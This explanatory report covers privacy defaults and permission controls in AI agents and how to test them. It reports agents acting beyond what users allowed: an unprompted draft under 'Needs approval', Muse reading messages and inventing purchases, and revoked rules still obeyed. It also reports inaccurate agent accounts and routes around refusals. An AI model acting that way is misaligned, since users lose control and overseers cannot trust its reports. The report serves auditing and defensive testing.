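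The case for a default is weakest when the company gains and the user gets little. Privacy International argues that training on users' data should be opt-in for everyone, and that a guide to opting out shouldn't be necessary. Automated review at least protects the person whose setting it changes, whereas training mostly benefits the developer. Any benefit to the user comes later, through a better product that people who opted out also receive.

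Contacts are worse off than any user because they have no settings to change. Developers should therefore choose defaults about contacts more cautiously than defaults about the user. For example, an agent could look up a friend's address when an errand requires it, but keep a lasting file on that friend only if the user asks for one.

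## Testing whether the controls work as described

Good defaults achieve little if the software doesn't follow them. Users learn most of what they know about an agent's controls from the company that sells it. Outside researchers have begun comparing companies' descriptions with what the products do, and have found that some controls are weaker than described.

### Tests of five agents

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested two chatbots (Claude and ChatGPT), two desktop agents (Claude Cowork and Codex) and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser. The models were Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini.

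The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment, such as a private browser window, with a dedicated account. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they asked each agent to do tasks it should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under every available setting in fresh sessions. Finally, they withdrew the permission, tried the tasks again, and checked whether the menus showed the change.

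| Agent | What the user could set | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | "Needs approval" sometimes let an action run without a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | The app had no way to withdraw the access |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Approval of each action | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No rules for the remote browser | The agent opened Gmail without the permission it needed elsewhere |
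| Codex | Automated review on or off, with off as the default | The choice applied to every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft while the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". The browser's log showed the request with the tag "approvalRequired: false". Michael and Roesner got the same result at least three times in June and July and concluded that a model was approving some actions without notifying the user. The log shows that the software didn't require approval, but not what made that decision. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request, but this is weak evidence because a model may not know how the software around it works.

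The action was harmless because the testers had asked for a draft, and nobody receives a draft until it is sent. Many users would be glad to skip that prompt. But a person who selects "Needs approval" expects a prompt every time, and the only other choices were to always allow the action or to block it.

The Cowork problem could do more damage, because reopening an old session could restore permission to delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and still had them when reopened, which contradicted a notice in the app. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could end the access only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, if it offered a way.

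During the tests, ChatGPT's agent mode provided no way to approve or refuse actions in the remote browser. According to OpenAI's help page, the agent asked before "consequential actions", so perhaps none of the test tasks met OpenAI's definition. Either way, users couldn't write their own definition.

### What has changed since

Michael and Roesner told Anthropic about the draft on July 2, 2026, and their paper records no reply. Anthropic has since made automated review the default in Claude Code and announced the same change for most Claude apps. It is better for users to learn about automatic approval from an announcement than from a browser log. But the announcement doesn't establish that "Needs approval" now always produces a prompt, or that an old Cowork session loses access to its folder.

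ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent, has a cloud browser that pauses for confirmations. This addresses the missing prompts more than the missing user rules. Both companies have also released newer models, so the results describe early summer, and someone would need to repeat the tests to know whether they still hold.

Other companies' agents have similar problems. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang analysed 18 web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026). According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang found permissions that were too coarse and ways to revoke access that were missing or deceptive. They also found that the access that took effect could be broader than what the user had agreed to during a task. For example, a user might agree to let an agent read one invitation and end up connecting the whole calendar.

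A control that only appears to revoke an agent's access is arguably worse than no control. Someone who can't find a "disconnect" button may remove the agent in the mail account's security settings, while someone who has clicked a button that does nothing will probably stop looking.

### Which controls exist

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) counts the controls that companies document. The October audit covered 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies, including Claude Code and OpenAI's dots but not Meta's Muse. A language model collected the privacy policies and help pages, and the researchers checked every page.

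| Documented control | Products that offer it |
|---|---:|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before actions | 19 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
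| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product. Nearly all the products let users delete data, but fewer than half had a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state. The low figure for human review matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's records contain a lot of information the user never typed.

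Some counts may be too low because the researchers worked from the United States and may have missed settings that appear only after a login or in a business contract. Kochar and colleagues also point out that the audit doesn't test whether any control works. It counts the "Needs approval" setting as a control whether or not a prompt appears.

A control's name can mislead users even when its description is accurate. Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps "incognito" threads for 24 hours. Companies may have good reasons to keep these chats, such as checking for abuse, but users could easily assume that a chat disappears when they close the window. Only 40% of the settings and actions in the audit had a documented default, so many users can't tell from the documentation whether they need to change anything.

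### Whether Muse read a journalist's messages

The dispute between Meta and Jason Aten, the *Inc.* columnist who said Muse read his messages without permission, may involve a similar misunderstanding. Meta replied that Muse can't read messages unless the user turns on both its Messages connector and Full Disk Access, the Mac permission that lets an app open other apps' files.

凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta described the steps in more detail. The user grants Full Disk Access, confirms it in the Mac's own settings, and waits while Muse restarts. Only then can the user choose how much access Muse gets to Messages. Singleton said that even a bug in Muse couldn't bypass the Mac's protections. But Aten reported that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

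*Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes an independent developer's test of part of Meta's account. Reece added code to his own Mac app, Micro.blog, to open the Messages database. Like Muse, the app runs outside Apple's sandbox. The Mac blocked the attempt because the app lacked Full Disk Access. When Reece tried to reach the database by controlling another app that might have that permission, the Mac displayed another prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

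This is good evidence that Muse couldn't have quietly opened the database with Full Disk Access off, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reading the same messages. *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) relays a Reuters finding that Muse could read Signal messages without connecting to Signal, for instance through notifications on Android phones. A person who leaves a messaging connector off may believe that the agent can't see any messages, when the setting blocks only one way of reading them.

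Muse's first explanation to Aten was that it had read his notifications. Reece considers this a hallucination. The explanation also seems to fit poorly with AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), which describes Muse taking past messages as well as new ones. Alternatively, Full Disk Access may have been on when Muse read the messages and off when Aten checked.

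The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened. A dated record of the Mac's permissions and of the files Muse opened might have shown it, but Reece notes that such an event is hard to reconstruct afterwards. A tester should therefore start recording before the agent does anything.

### A procedure for testing an agent

The following tests need accounts created for the purpose, invented personal data, and recipients whom the tester controls. Before starting, the tester should save dated screenshots of every permission and note the app version and, if possible, the model version.

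| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plant marked false data and give the agent a task | Only the facts the task needs reach the recipient | Any other marked fact appears in a message, form, search or tool call |
| Revoke access, then retry in old and new sessions | Both sessions fail to read the account | Either session returns something added after the revocation |
| Refuse an action | The agent stops, asks, or suggests something with a different result | The refused result happens by another route |
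| Compare the agent's record with outside logs | Every outside action appears in both | An action is missing from one of them, or the record shows an approval nobody gave |
| Request deletion | The marked facts don't come back, and a data export doesn't contain them | A new session or an export contains one |

The tester should plant a different false fact in each location, so that a leak reveals its source. One invented phone number might appear only in the mailbox and another only in the calendar. An email address that exists in a single document is especially useful, because any message sent to it shows that somebody used the document. The task should require one of these facts, because otherwise an agent that does nothing will pass. The tester has to look for paraphrases as well as exact copies, because "she's having surgery on the 9th" leaks a calendar entry without copying it.

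To test revocation, the tester should first confirm that the agent can read the account, then disconnect the agent and add a new marked item to the account. If the agent finds the new item, it still has access. If it can retrieve only the old items, it is using a saved copy, which must be deleted separately. Repeating the test an hour later can show whether access ended immediately or continued until a temporary token expired.

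Tests should also check whether withdrawn rules still affect what an agent does. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five agent-memory systems an old rule and its replacement, then had agents based on nine models make decisions from what the systems returned. In one case, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule didn't. None of the systems enforced revocation in every case. Two returned both rules and always ranked the old one higher, and agents using those two systems chose the unsafe action over 40% of the time. A user who let an agent give out their address for months and then told it never to do so again should check that the earlier permission no longer has any effect.

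If the tester refuses to let an agent email a file, the agent might create a public link, attach the file to a calendar invitation or pass the job to another agent. Claude Code tells its agent to look for a safer approach after a refusal, so suggesting an alternative isn't a failure in itself. The tester checks whether the recipient gets the file. To test reading in the same way, the tester can leave a messaging connector off but allow notifications, send a marked message from a second phone, and ask the agent about it.

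Michael and Roesner found the unapproved draft by comparing Claude's settings with the browser's log. A log on the user's computer can miss what a cloud agent does, so the tester also needs the connected accounts' activity logs and the recipients' inboxes. The tester should look both for actions the agent didn't report and for reported actions that never happened. Constantin relays a Reuters report that Muse had invented purchases, and bank records would have shown that those purchases didn't exist.

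**Deletion.** The tester should disconnect the source first, or the agent may read the fact again. After deleting the conversation and any memories, the tester asks about the fact in a new session, then asks again when the company's stated deletion period ends. If the fact doesn't come up, that shows only that the product no longer returns it. Kochar and colleagues note that users can inspect their own device for leftover data but have to trust the company when the agent runs in the cloud. Checking the company's logs and backups would require an auditor with access to them.

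### How many clean runs are enough

One clear failure proves that a control can fail, but showing that failures are rare takes far more testing. If an agent leaks in 3% of runs, a tester who runs it ten times has about a 74% chance of seeing no leaks.

The arithmetic is the same as for the 72 prompt injection scenarios. With a failure rate of 1% and independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures first drops below 5% at 299 runs:

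0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

About 300 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Each test needs its own runs, because runs with marked data don't measure whether revocation works. A tester who wants to allow one failure has to plan for 473 runs from the start, because adding runs after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the agent seem safer than it is.

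The tester should start each run with a fresh session and empty memory, and vary the task, wording, recipient and type of data, to keep the runs close to independent. For a control that ordinary software enforces, such as a cancelled token, testing each combination of account, device and session age will probably reveal more than repeating the same one.

Missed leaks also weaken the result. If the tester's search catches only half of all leaks, 300 runs with no detected leaks put the upper bound on the true leak rate at about 2%. The tester can estimate the catch rate by inserting known leaks into the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

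Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. At that rate, an agent that sends 20 messages a day would leak about once every five days. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 test runs without a leak. Developers can automate these runs and repeat them whenever the model, connectors or permission software changes. Individual users can't run that many, but trying each test once before connecting a real inbox could still reveal a control that fails every time.
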